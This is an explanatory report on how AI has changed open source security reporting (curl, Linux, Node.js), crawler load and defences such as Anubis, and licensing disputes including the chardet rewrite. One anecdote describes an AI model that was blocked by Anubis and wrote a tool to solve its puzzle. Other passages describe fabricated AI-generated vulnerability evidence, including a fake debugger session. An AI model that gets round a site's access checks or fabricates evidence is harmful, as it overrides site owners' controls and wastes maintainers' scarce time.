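Maintainers can close a suspicious pull request unread and usually lose no more than a patch, but dismissing a report of a security flaw unread may leave their users open to attack. They therefore have to read security reports from strangers, which AI has made much quicker to write. The best-documented case is the data-transfer tool curl. Manufacturers build it into phones, cars and televisions, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations.

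### Paying for flaws

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform where companies and open source projects receive such reports. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time the bounty ended on 31 January 2026, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026).

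For most of those years, the confirmed rate, the share of reports that the project accepted as real vulnerabilities, was above 15 per cent. In 2025 it fell below 5 per cent. That July, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about two reports were arriving each week and about a fifth of them were clearly AI slop. Most of the false reports therefore had no obvious sign of AI. Stenberg called these "human slop" but suspected that AI was involved in many of them too.

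### A flaw that did not exist

In May 2025 somebody reported a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a test setup, code to trigger the supposed flaw, and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Stenberg said in a conference talk that the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

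Maintainers normally take this kind of evidence as a sign that the reporter has done the work. Somebody has to search the code and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting such a report. Stenberg admitted he spent far too long on this one. He has since learned some of the signs of AI writing, such as excessive politeness, perfect English and many bulleted lists. When he asked reporters questions, they often relayed a chatbot's answers.

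The project tried several ways to stop these reports:

- It added a question about AI use to the submission form. Reporters answered honestly three or four times, and then people stopped admitting to it.
- It banned people, but they could open a new account the next day.
- It ridiculed bad reports in public, which helped a little.
- It relied on HackerOne's reputation scores, which fall when a project rejects a report. This worries only people who want to keep their account.

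All of these measures work only on reporters who have something to lose. A refundable fee would have given the others something to lose, but Stenberg thought it was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

Ending the bounty was meant to remove the motive instead. Stenberg suspected that people were after the money, since they labelled every report critical, the level that paid the most. But he had also noticed that many sincerely believed they were helping, and removing the money gave them no reason to stop. At the talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its reports had risen by 600 per cent.

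### Better reports, and more of them

When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. A few days later, Stenberg saw little difference. By late February, when he wrote *curl security moves again* (2026), the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", but he couldn't tell whether ending the bounty or changing platforms was responsible. GitHub was a poor fit because it emailed the full text of secret reports, gave curl no way to publish rejected reports, and had no labels for marking slop. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards.

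The reports that came in after that were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the confirmed rate was 15 to 16 per cent, at least as high as before AI, and that curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025. When someone asked online what curl had done, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

curl had dropped its rewards and changed platforms twice in two months, which may have driven away some careless reporters, but that doesn't explain why so many more people sent accurate reports without being paid. The Linux kernel's reports also improved from the start of the year, which supports Stenberg's explanation. In October, he wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that slop reports had been practically gone since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and every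 one involved AI.

Most of these accurate reports do not describe vulnerabilities. About 15 per cent do, and during 2026 roughly another 43 per cent have described ordinary bugs, so about three reports in five identify something that needs fixing in the code. The others probably include duplicates and misunderstandings. In one week in April, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg noted that several recent reports had turned out to be about unclear documentation.

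The number of reports has kept growing. By May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). For several days in October it got about ten a day. In April Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he raised this to at least 60. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81, a number that had taken more than six years to reach under the bounty. Recent findings tend to be less serious, so the comparison somewhat overstates the value of the new reports, but curl plainly didn't need to pay people to look for flaws.

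### Staff hours per real vulnerability

According to Stenberg's figures from July 2025, three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. One report therefore took roughly 1.5 to 12 person-hours.

The team reads 20 reports for every real vulnerability when 5 per cent of reports are confirmed, and fewer than seven when 15 per cent are. The table uses the same hours per report for both periods.

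| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 15% |
| Staff hours per report | 1.5 to 12 | 1.5 to 12 |
| Staff hours per real vulnerability | 30 to 240 | 10 to 80 |
| Real vulnerabilities per week | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Total staff hours per week | 3 to 24 | 10.5 to 84 |

Finding each real vulnerability now takes a third as much reading as before, so by the break-even rule for reviewing, the reports have become a much better use of time. But the team's weekly work has more than tripled. In 2025 Stenberg worked on curl full-time, while some of his colleagues might have had three hours a week for it, which a single report could use up. In October, ten reports a day would have taken 15 hours of work a day even at the fastest rate.

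The table also leaves out the work that follows once the team confirms a vulnerability. Suppose the patch, the announcement and other follow-up work take another ten hours. That would add one hour a week in mid-2025, when curl confirmed a vulnerability about every ten weeks, and more than ten hours a week in spring 2026.

Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk in October, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which the imbalance is even larger. Scanning a business application with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting fixes. Contrast Security sells security products, and the half-hour is an assumption, but it is the lowest of Stenberg's own figures for one person's time.

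### Why an accurate report takes longer

The curl team can drop a fabricated report as soon as it finds the fabrication, but it has to take an accurate one through the whole disclosure process and find out which version introduced the bug. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per issue, although the fix itself is usually quick.

Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability is especially hard, and AI isn't much help. Models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that combination, or the fault would appear every time, so any developer would notice it during testing. Each report may still run to hundreds of lines and repeat itself. Curl's team, like Django's, has to pick out near-duplicates because different people run the same tools.

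AI has made some of the work easier. Reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. Stenberg would like reporters to start with a short explanation in their own words, and the project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks them to write briefly in their "own human voice".

### Why curl can't ignore them

People who object to AI have told Stenberg to ignore these reports. He replies that a vulnerability is dangerous to users no matter how somebody found it. The law doesn't oblige curl to fix anything, but some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases, and the project's reputation also depends on secure releases. This weakens the case for extending a ban on AI-written code to security reports, because a project can do without a stranger's feature, but attackers can exploit a real vulnerability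 whether or not the maintainers have read the report.

Curl also can't dismiss the minor vulnerabilities. It assigns its own CVE numbers, but if it refuses to assign one to a genuine vulnerability, someone else can do so through the CVE system's appeals process, and curl would still have to deal with it. Stenberg can only be stricter about what counts as genuine, and he has begun rejecting more reports of flaws that don't harm actual users.

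In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, and worked on parts of the code they had neglected. One person emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored, and nobody needed an emergency CVE number.

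Stenberg thought some worried companies might buy support contracts, which remained in force during the break, but none did. He concludes that commercial users weren't worried, though they may simply not have noticed the break. People kept looking for flaws in other projects. Stenberg belongs to several of those projects' security teams, and the reports they received hardly slowed down in July. When he wrote about the break, he didn't know whether attackers had benefited from it, but he said he would be surprised if they had.

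### Minor flaws in public

On 26 October curl stopped handling most vulnerabilities in secret. People now report flaws of LOW and MEDIUM severity on its public issue tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the flood of reports as the only reason for the change. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90 per cent of submissions were below HIGH.

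Public handling doesn't reduce the work on each report, but it lets more people share that work. Outsiders can debate the severity, improve the patch, help with the advisory and check the fix before it ships. Whenever curl announces a vulnerability, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix, and curl's maintainers would rather they did this before the release.

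Attackers can also read the issue tracker. For a HIGH or CRITICAL flaw, curl adds the fix to its public code no more than 48 hours before the release. It now merges fixes for lesser flaws as soon as they work, which may be weeks before the release that includes them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time. He thinks people are unlikely to post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate how serious a flaw is.

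Pull requests written with AI also rose steeply at curl in the autumn. Some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected they didn't understand their own changes. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, he announced that each contributor, whether or not they use AI, could have only two pull requests open at once. He wants people to get one change right before they send more.

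### Forty-five findings from Anthropic

At the end of October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open source projects for security flaws. On 5 November curl received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated one MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Anthropic also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs. Curl had not yet examined those 23 when Stenberg (2026) published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

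He posted the 45 reports on the public tracker over several days, to spare the team from getting them all at once. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have replaced safe code and introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

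So 41 of the 45 findings identified real faults, a far higher share than in curl's ordinary reports, but only five were the vulnerabilities Anthropic had claimed. Part of this gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a LOW vulnerability. Many reports came with patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later. No user had ever complained about these faults, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

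The scanner has also found a much more serious flaw, which Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report on 15 September, before curl enrolled. Curl rated the flaw HIGH. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that when a program uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released. The server could fill that memory with its own data and so make curl run an attacker's code. This required an upload of about the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, so an attack was more likely to crash the program than to take it over. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version two weeks early. Stenberg highly recommends the report, which came with a complete environment for reproducing the attack.

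A project could ask to see only findings that Anthropic rates MEDIUM or higher. In November this would have cut the 45 reports to one, which curl downgraded to LOW. But curl would have missed the other four vulnerabilities and dozens of real bugs. Stenberg also points out that other people with similar tools would probably have found the flaws and reported them separately if Anthropic hadn't.

An earlier result shows how much the findings depend on who is looking and how. In May, curl received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model through a Linux Foundation scheme for open source projects. Of the five vulnerabilities the scan reported, curl confirmed one, judged one an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives, according to the post by Stenberg that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Other researchers then searched for vulnerabilities, and curl's June release fixed a record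 18 CVEs. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, reported six of them and published its own account of the findings (AISLE, 2026).

Stenberg has only praise for Aisle. Its staff check what their tools find and have written several dozen changes to curl, tasks that other reporters leave to the maintainers. By October their work had led to 35 CVEs, more than anyone else had ever found in the project.

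### Linux, Node.js and the Internet Bug Bounty

The Linux kernel has gone through the same two stages as curl. Its security list used to get two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten a week, and the increase was all slop. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, most of them correct, according to kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison. The team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

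In May, according to Slashdot, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug was already fixed. Several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, according to the kernel's documentation. As a result, the kernel project treats bugs found with AI as public, Tom's Hardware reports, and people must send them directly to the relevant maintainers with a reproducer they have verified.

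The reasoning is that a flaw isn't worth keeping secret if anyone with the same tools can find it. This approach goes further than curl's policy, which still keeps serious flaws private. It is also riskier, because a flaw that several researchers can find may still be unknown to most attackers, and publishing it before there is a fix reveals it to them.

Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, clearly went through the first stage. It received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, compared with a usual six or seven a month by NodeSource's count. It responded by requiring a minimum score on HackerOne's "Signal", a measure of how often someone's past reports were valid. Because a new account has no score, people can't get around the requirement by opening one, as they did with curl's bans.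 But honest beginners can't report directly either, and since 19 February they have had to contact the security team through a chat channel first. Node.js hasn't published the share of reports it confirmed as valid later in the year, so it isn't clear whether its reports have improved as curl's did.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run by HackerOne that has paid more than $1.5 million for flaws found in open source software, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. The fund paid only for vulnerabilities that a project had already confirmed, fixed and announced, so slop can't have been using up its money. HackerOne (2026) explains that AI has helped people find flaws faster than open source projects can fix them. The fund gave 80 per cent of each reward to the finder and 20 per cent to the project, which made sense when finding flaws was the hard part. HackerOne is now reconsidering how to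 divide the money.

When Stenberg asked on social media in April whether other projects were seeing the same change as curl, people from 27 projects said they were, including Firefox, Git and Wireshark. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed nothing had little reason to answer. But two of the projects, Django and Python, have records that show similar growth. Immich was also among the 27, so its ban on AI-written contributions evidently hasn't stopped the reports.

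The curl maintainers chose to end their bounty because of slop. Node.js had to pause its own when the Internet Bug Bounty, which funded its rewards, stopped paying, because the project has no budget to replace them, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js volunteers still handle every report.

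## Crawler traffic and the defences against it

Crawlers mostly use up server capacity and the time of the administrators who keep the servers running, whereas pull requests and security reports use up maintainers' time. Much of the crawler load is unnecessary, because many crawlers download a forge's web pages one at a time when they could copy an open source project's whole history with a single command.

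### Why pages cost more than a clone

The `git clone` command downloads every version of every file in a project that uses Git, the program most projects use to record their changes. The server can send most of this from compressed files it has already prepared. However, it usually has to build a web page about an old version on request, which means looking up the version, often comparing it with another one, and turning the result into a page.

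The number of possible pages grows quickly. A project with 500 files and 1,000 commits (recorded changes) could have 500,000 pages that each show one file at one point in its history, even if most of the files never changed. Comparing any two commits gives almost 500,000 more. An issue tracker with five filters of ten options each can produce 100,000 different lists, and each list may need its own database query. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues report that crawlers at Codeberg request all of these kinds of page.

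Caching keeps ready-made copies of popular pages, so it doesn't help much with pages that people rarely read. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has the same problem. The Signpost (2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic.

Linux is an extreme case. Konstantin Ryabitsev helps run git.kernel.org, where Linux developers publish their code. In *Creepy crawlies* (2026), he counts about 1.48 million commits in Linux and 922 copies of the project on the site. The copies share nearly all their data on disk, but each has its own web pages, so the site has about 1.4 billion commit pages. At the current rate of six million requests a day, fetching every page would take more than seven months, and almost all the pages would be duplicates.

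Cloning repositories also puts load on servers. The developers of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, run many automated tests that start by fetching code, and the bandwidth became a significant cost. According to *GNOME GitLab Git traffic caching* (2026), they sent anonymous users to copies on GitHub for a time, then built a cache for repeated requests. Shallow clones, which leave out the history, can be worse for the server than full ones. Ryabitsev explains that for each shallow clone, the server has to gather about a gigabyte of data, compress it and hold it in memory.

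### How heavy the load is

git.kernel.org uses 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores, about a sixth of its capacity, solely to build commit pages for crawlers. Clones take about 10 cores and people browsing the site about 2.5, according to Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026), based on figures read from Ryabitsev's chart. Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2 per cent of requests are legitimate. The site is still usually fast, and when it goes down, the cause is usually badly designed CI rather than crawlers.

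Other hosts have had outages. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a crawler using addresses belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba made the GitLab forge of KDE, another Linux desktop, temporarily inaccessible to its developers in March 2025. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs* (DeVault, 2026), SourceHut's founder also blames crawlers for outages.

It is often unclear who runs these crawlers. Ryabitsev blames companies that train AI models, which would explain why the crawlers fetch old commits that people wrote without AI. But a participant in a discussion of the kernel's traffic called AI training "a best guess", since the crawlers pose as ordinary browsers.

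In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. Wikimedia attributed the traffic to agents, so crawling for training data isn't the only source of AI traffic.

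### robots.txt and address blocking

A site can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages crawlers should avoid, but a crawler's operator can choose to ignore it. Search companies had a reason to cooperate, since sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, showing that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI's 1,700, and Anthropic's 73,000.

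OpenAI publishes the names and address ranges of its declared crawlers, so administrators can recognise and block them. SourceHut was willing to allow such crawlers. DeVault (2025) proposed terms that would let crawlers collect data in bulk for certain purposes if they obey robots.txt, give contact details and don't slow the service for others. But Wikimedia found that some crawlers ignore robots.txt and get around rate limits. It also found that big companies don't always know how much they take, because several of their teams may collect the same data.

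Administrators can also refuse requests from particular addresses. This worked at first on git.kernel.org, because crawlers identified themselves. When operators began disguising their crawlers as browsers, the administrators banned individual addresses and later whole hosting networks. Now the requests come from millions of home and mobile connections. Some app makers earn money by letting other people's traffic pass through their users' phones and televisions. Each address sends a handful of requests and then stops, so a ban comes too late.

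In August 2026, the code forge of Friendica, a social network, issued 141,090 challenges to 136,393 different addresses in about four hours (utzer, 2026). Blocking every address after its first request would have stopped only about 3 per cent of these requests. Most of the traffic went to a single list of pull requests, and a temporary limit on that page kept the rest of the forge working.

That month, a crawler got past the defences of the maintainers of GHC, the Haskell compiler, because it identified itself as "Lightpanda" and the filter was set to match "LightPanda". Magnus Viernickel found that it had used 1.4 million IP addresses in 225 countries in about a day. Blocking the correct spelling cut the load drastically, but only because the operator hadn't disguised the crawler. About 21,000 of the addresses belonged to SpaceX, which Viernickel took as a sign that the company was responsible.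 They could also be the home connections of customers of SpaceX's Starlink internet service.

### What proof of work costs

Anubis, a program by Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the site will load. The browser combines a string from the server with one number after another and runs each combination through SHA-256, a function whose output is unpredictable. It stops when the output starts with enough zeroes. Each digit of the output has 16 possible values, so a puzzle that requires *d* zeroes takes 16^*d* attempts on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation. By default the browser then gets a pass that lasts a week.

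Ormandy, in *Anubis*, argues that solving the puzzles costs a crawler almost nothing. A free cloud machine could make about two million attempts a second, enough at the default difficulty of 4 to get a week's pass to each of 11,508 sites in about six minutes. That assumes the crawler can keep using each pass. The kernel's puzzle includes the visitor's address, so a crawler that changes address every four pages has to solve it again each time.

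The table uses that less favourable assumption. The browser speed is an estimate from *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026), the crawler's speed comes from Ormandy, and the price of 5 cents per core-hour is an assumption.

| Difficulty | Average attempts | Calculation time for one visitor | Crawler's computing time per million pages | Crawler's cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
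| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 hours | $0.11 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 seconds | 35 hours | $1.74 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 556 hours | $28 |

Ten million pages at difficulty 5 would cost a crawler about $17, which won't deter a well-funded company. Raising the difficulty by one level multiplies the work by 16 for crawlers and visitors alike, so visitors would be waiting half a minute before the crawler's bill reached $30 per million pages. Visitors also wait longer than the times in the table, because the page has to load and reload. Zakaria puts the total wait at 1 to 5 seconds for difficulty 4 and 5 to 15 seconds for difficulty 5.

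Anubis worked very well at first. Slashdot reported in March 2025 that when GNOME introduced it, only 2,690 of 84,056 requests (about 3.2 per cent) got through, probably because most crawlers couldn't run the puzzle's code at all. A crawler's operator has to fix that only once. At git.kernel.org, setting the puzzle to difficulty 4 kept the crawlers out for a few months, and raising it to 5 kept them out for a few more. Now about a third of the requests for commits get through.

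Stopping the other two-thirds is still useful. If those requests took as much processing to answer as the ones that get through, the crawlers would occupy about half of the site's processors instead of a sixth. The effect on a small site is harder to judge. *I Survived My First Probably-AI-Related DDoS* describes a server that had run at full capacity for about a week in July 2026. The traffic subsided after the owner installed Anubis, but the owner couldn't tell whether Anubis was the reason or the crawlers had finished.

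Iaso has since added a puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing power, and expects it to defeat solvers that run on graphics chips (*It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*). This should reduce the crawler's speed advantage over an ordinary browser, but even if the crawler in the table were as slow as a visitor's browser, a million pages at difficulty 5 would cost only about $7.

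### Decoys, caches and payment

Some administrators give crawlers worthless pages to read. Iocaine, for example, generates meaningless text with links to more of it, which takes far less work than looking up an old commit. A site can send suspected crawlers directly to this text or link to it from real pages. One forge operator who replied to Ryabitsev is trying the second method, which still lets crawlers read real pages but diverts some of their requests. The first method saves more work if the site identifies crawlers correctly, but a reader mistaken for a crawler sees nonsense.

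A site can also reduce the work needed to answer each request. Varnish Software's *The agents are coming for the web and the web isn’t ready* proposes storing each kernel commit page once instead of 922 times. Varnish sells caching software, but the idea suits this traffic because the 922 copies contain mostly the same commits. It would help less with comparisons between arbitrary commits because there are so many possible pairs.

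Sites could charge heavy users to cover the cost of serving them. Wikimedia has been working on a way to identify automated traffic so that it can offer high-volume users different levels of access, according to Constellation Research's *AI’s insatiable demand for data is crushing Wikimedia’s infrastructure*. Such a scheme could work for companies that want reliable access and are willing to identify themselves, but not for operators who hide behind millions of home connections. Forges could charge only for faster or more convenient access, because the code itself is free to clone.

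### Who else gets blocked

People without a modern browser bear much of the burden of these defences. Zakaria notes that text-only browsers and feed readers can't run the puzzle, and phones solve it slowly and use up battery. Ryabitsev says that solving it at difficulty 5 makes a phone uncomfortably warm. Zakaria estimates that a million two-second waits a day would add up to about 23 years of people's time annually.

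Blocking by address can exclude innocent users. Administrators of Pagure, a forge run by the Linux distribution Fedora, once blocked all of Brazil after other measures failed, according to Slashdot. Archives and search engines also send crawlers, so administrators have to make exceptions for the ones they want. Researchers may lose access to bulk queries. A Fedora administrator writes in *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them* that Anubis stopped nearly all crawlers from known cloud providers but also broke some users' workflows, which the team was fixing as people reported them.

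Defences meant for bulk crawlers also block agents acting for a single person. Zakaria was writing a patch for Linux and asked an AI model to read the relevant mailing-list thread, but Anubis blocked it. The model then wrote a tool to solve Anubis's puzzle, so the inconvenience was brief. Anyone running a crawler can now use the same tool.

Ryabitsev is also turning off some of git.kernel.org's features for visitors who aren't logged in, so that crawlers have fewer pages to request. Simon Peyton Jones, one of GHC's original developers, suggested giving logged-in users a fast server and everyone else a read-only copy. Another GHC contributor, Julian Ospald, replied that maintainers shouldn't have to become experts in this and proposed relying on hosted services. GNOME still runs its own forge but is replacing Anubis with protection from a sponsor, Fastly. A project that does this saves its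 administrators work but becomes more dependent on a company's generosity.

### The €3,700 drive

Hardware has become more expensive too. Codeberg says that a type of drive it bought for €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700, and it blames the increase on the training and use of LLMs. Codeberg owns its servers, so it pays the higher price only when it replaces drives or adds new ones, for example if crawler traffic forces it to expand.

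Market data supports much of the explanation. Contract prices for server solid-state drives rose by more than 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* by the research firm TrendForce. TrendForce's later reports give rises of more than 70 per cent for the next quarter, a revised figure, and 48 to 53 per cent for spring 2026. Together these increases roughly triple the price, which would take a €700 drive to about €2,100. The remaining €1,600 may reflect earlier price rises, or the difference between what large customers and a small association pay.

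TrendForce names AI as the main cause of the recent price increases, but not the only one. Its *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* attributes the shortage to a surge in AI agents and says double booking, in which buyers place duplicate orders, also pushed up prices. Other TrendForce reports mention a shortage of hard disks and demand for ordinary servers, and TechRadar adds that manufacturers have been cautious about expanding production. AI demand therefore probably explains a large part of the extra €3,000, though these figures can't separate its effect from that of the other causes.

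## Licences, AI rewrites and projects that close their code

Blocking crawlers can protect a server, but it doesn't affect code that somebody has already copied, whereas a licence applies to every copy. Some maintainers want to use licences to keep their code out of AI training, while other developers use AI to escape a licence's conditions. Courts have settled very little of this.

### What licences require

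Copyright normally prevents people from copying or adapting code without permission. An open source licence gives everyone that permission, with conditions that apply when they distribute the code. Permissive licences have much lighter conditions than copyleft ones.

| Licence | Type | Main condition for anyone who distributes the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0BSD | Permissive | None |
| MIT | Permissive | Include the copyright notice and the licence text |
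| LGPL | Copyleft | Keep modified versions of the library under the LGPL; programs that only use the library can have other terms |
| GPL | Copyleft | Put the whole program that contains the code under the GPL |

None of these licences clearly settles whether a company may train a model on the code. A model is a huge set of numbers adjusted by training on millions of projects. It can sometimes reproduce passages of code, but nobody can find a particular library by inspecting the numbers. If a court treated the model as a copy of MIT-licensed code, the developer would have to include an enormous list of copyright notices when distributing it. If a court treated it as a modified version of GPL-licensed code, the developer might have to release the model under the GPL. If it is neither, the licence conditions don't apply to the model, though they could still apply when it reproduces somebody's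 code.

In the US, the company may not need a licence, because fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. If it doesn't need permission, it doesn't have to meet the licence's conditions. So if training is fair use, copyright protects copyleft code from training no more than it protects permissively licensed code.

### What courts have decided

The main case about code is Doe v. GitHub, which anonymous programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The programmers had published open source code on GitHub and alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced it almost word for word without their names or licence terms. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that prohibits intentionally removing copyright information from a work.

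The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, rejected this claim on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. On this reasoning, a model that repeats somebody's code without their name doesn't break this part of the DMCA.

The court did not decide whether training on open source code is legal. The programmers' remaining claims didn't include ordinary copyright infringement, so the judges didn't need to consider fair use. The court also refused to hear the programmers' theory about how the companies used code as input to their models, because the programmers hadn't given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Other plaintiffs could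 still try that argument.

Two claims for breach of contract also remain. One is that the companies broke the terms of open source licences. That claim survived the first round of dismissals in 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. It may be the most important part of the case for maintainers, because the plaintiffs are using it to ask a court to enforce the licences themselves.

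Some advocates for programmers welcomed the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, argues in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) that the claim would have stretched a narrow rule into a new source of copyright liability. According to PayAuthors (2026), a news service about AI copyright, Anthropic cited the ruling the next day in its defence against music publishers, who are also suing it under the DMCA.

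Most of what US courts have said about training and fair use comes from cases about text. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the first three decisions:

- In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library of pirated books was not. The parties settled.
- In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use, but found for Meta because the authors had argued their case poorly.
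- In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the judge rejected fair use for a legal research company that had trained its search tool on a competitor's material.

The Third Circuit, another appeals court, has since also ruled against Ross. It stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

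Ohio State University Libraries (2026) explain that all three cases depended mainly on whether the new use transformed the material and whether it harmed the market for the original. Both factors counted against Ross because its tool competed with the service whose material it had copied. Open source authors may struggle to prove market harm because they give their code away. A company that sells licences alongside a free version would have a better argument, particularly if a model helped someone build a replacement.

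Site owners don't seem to have much of a claim against crawlers' operators who ignore their robots.txt files either. In December 2025, a New York judge held in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt does not breach the DMCA's rules against circumventing technical protection, as Sookman (2025) reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which represented defendants in Doe v. GitHub, thinks judges are moving towards the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but it didn't expect final answers in 2026.

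### The rewriting of chardet

Developers can already use a trained model to rewrite a copyleft program and publish the result under another licence, whatever courts decide about training. The best-known case is chardet, a Python library that detects a file's character encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into text. People download it more than 130 million times a month.

Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ code into Python, and released it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over the library the following year. In 2015, Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library that ships with Python, but the LGPL ruled it out. Changing a licence usually requires the consent of everyone who has contributed code, as tuananh (2026) notes in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*.

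In February 2026, Blanchard rewrote chardet with Claude in five days. He started with an empty repository and a list of requirements, and told Claude not to use any GPL or LGPL code. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March and describes it as an MIT-licensed rewrite, 41 times as fast as the previous version and slightly more accurate. The new version kept the old name and interface, so existing programs could switch without changes.

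Two days later, Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub to object. Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*. Pilgrim argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling it a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers knew the original so well. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard admitted to knowing the old code thoroughly, but replied that the test was whether the new code derived from it, and that this could be measured.

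He used JPlag for this. Universities use the tool to detect plagiarism, and it ignores variable names and formatting, so renaming variables doesn't hide copied code.

| chardet versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

The averages are misleading. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code, yet its average similarity to 5.2.0 is only 3.30 per cent because Blanchard had added a lot of other code. The maximum is a better guide, and at 1.30 per cent it is still very low. The matches were routine code such as import statements. A second tool found slightly more overlap, including a table of equivalent encodings, which Blanchard says any such library would need.

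Low similarity doesn't prove independence. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also look very different, but most people would still consider it derived from the original. US courts can compare how programs are organised as well as their text. They first set aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, then compare what is left.

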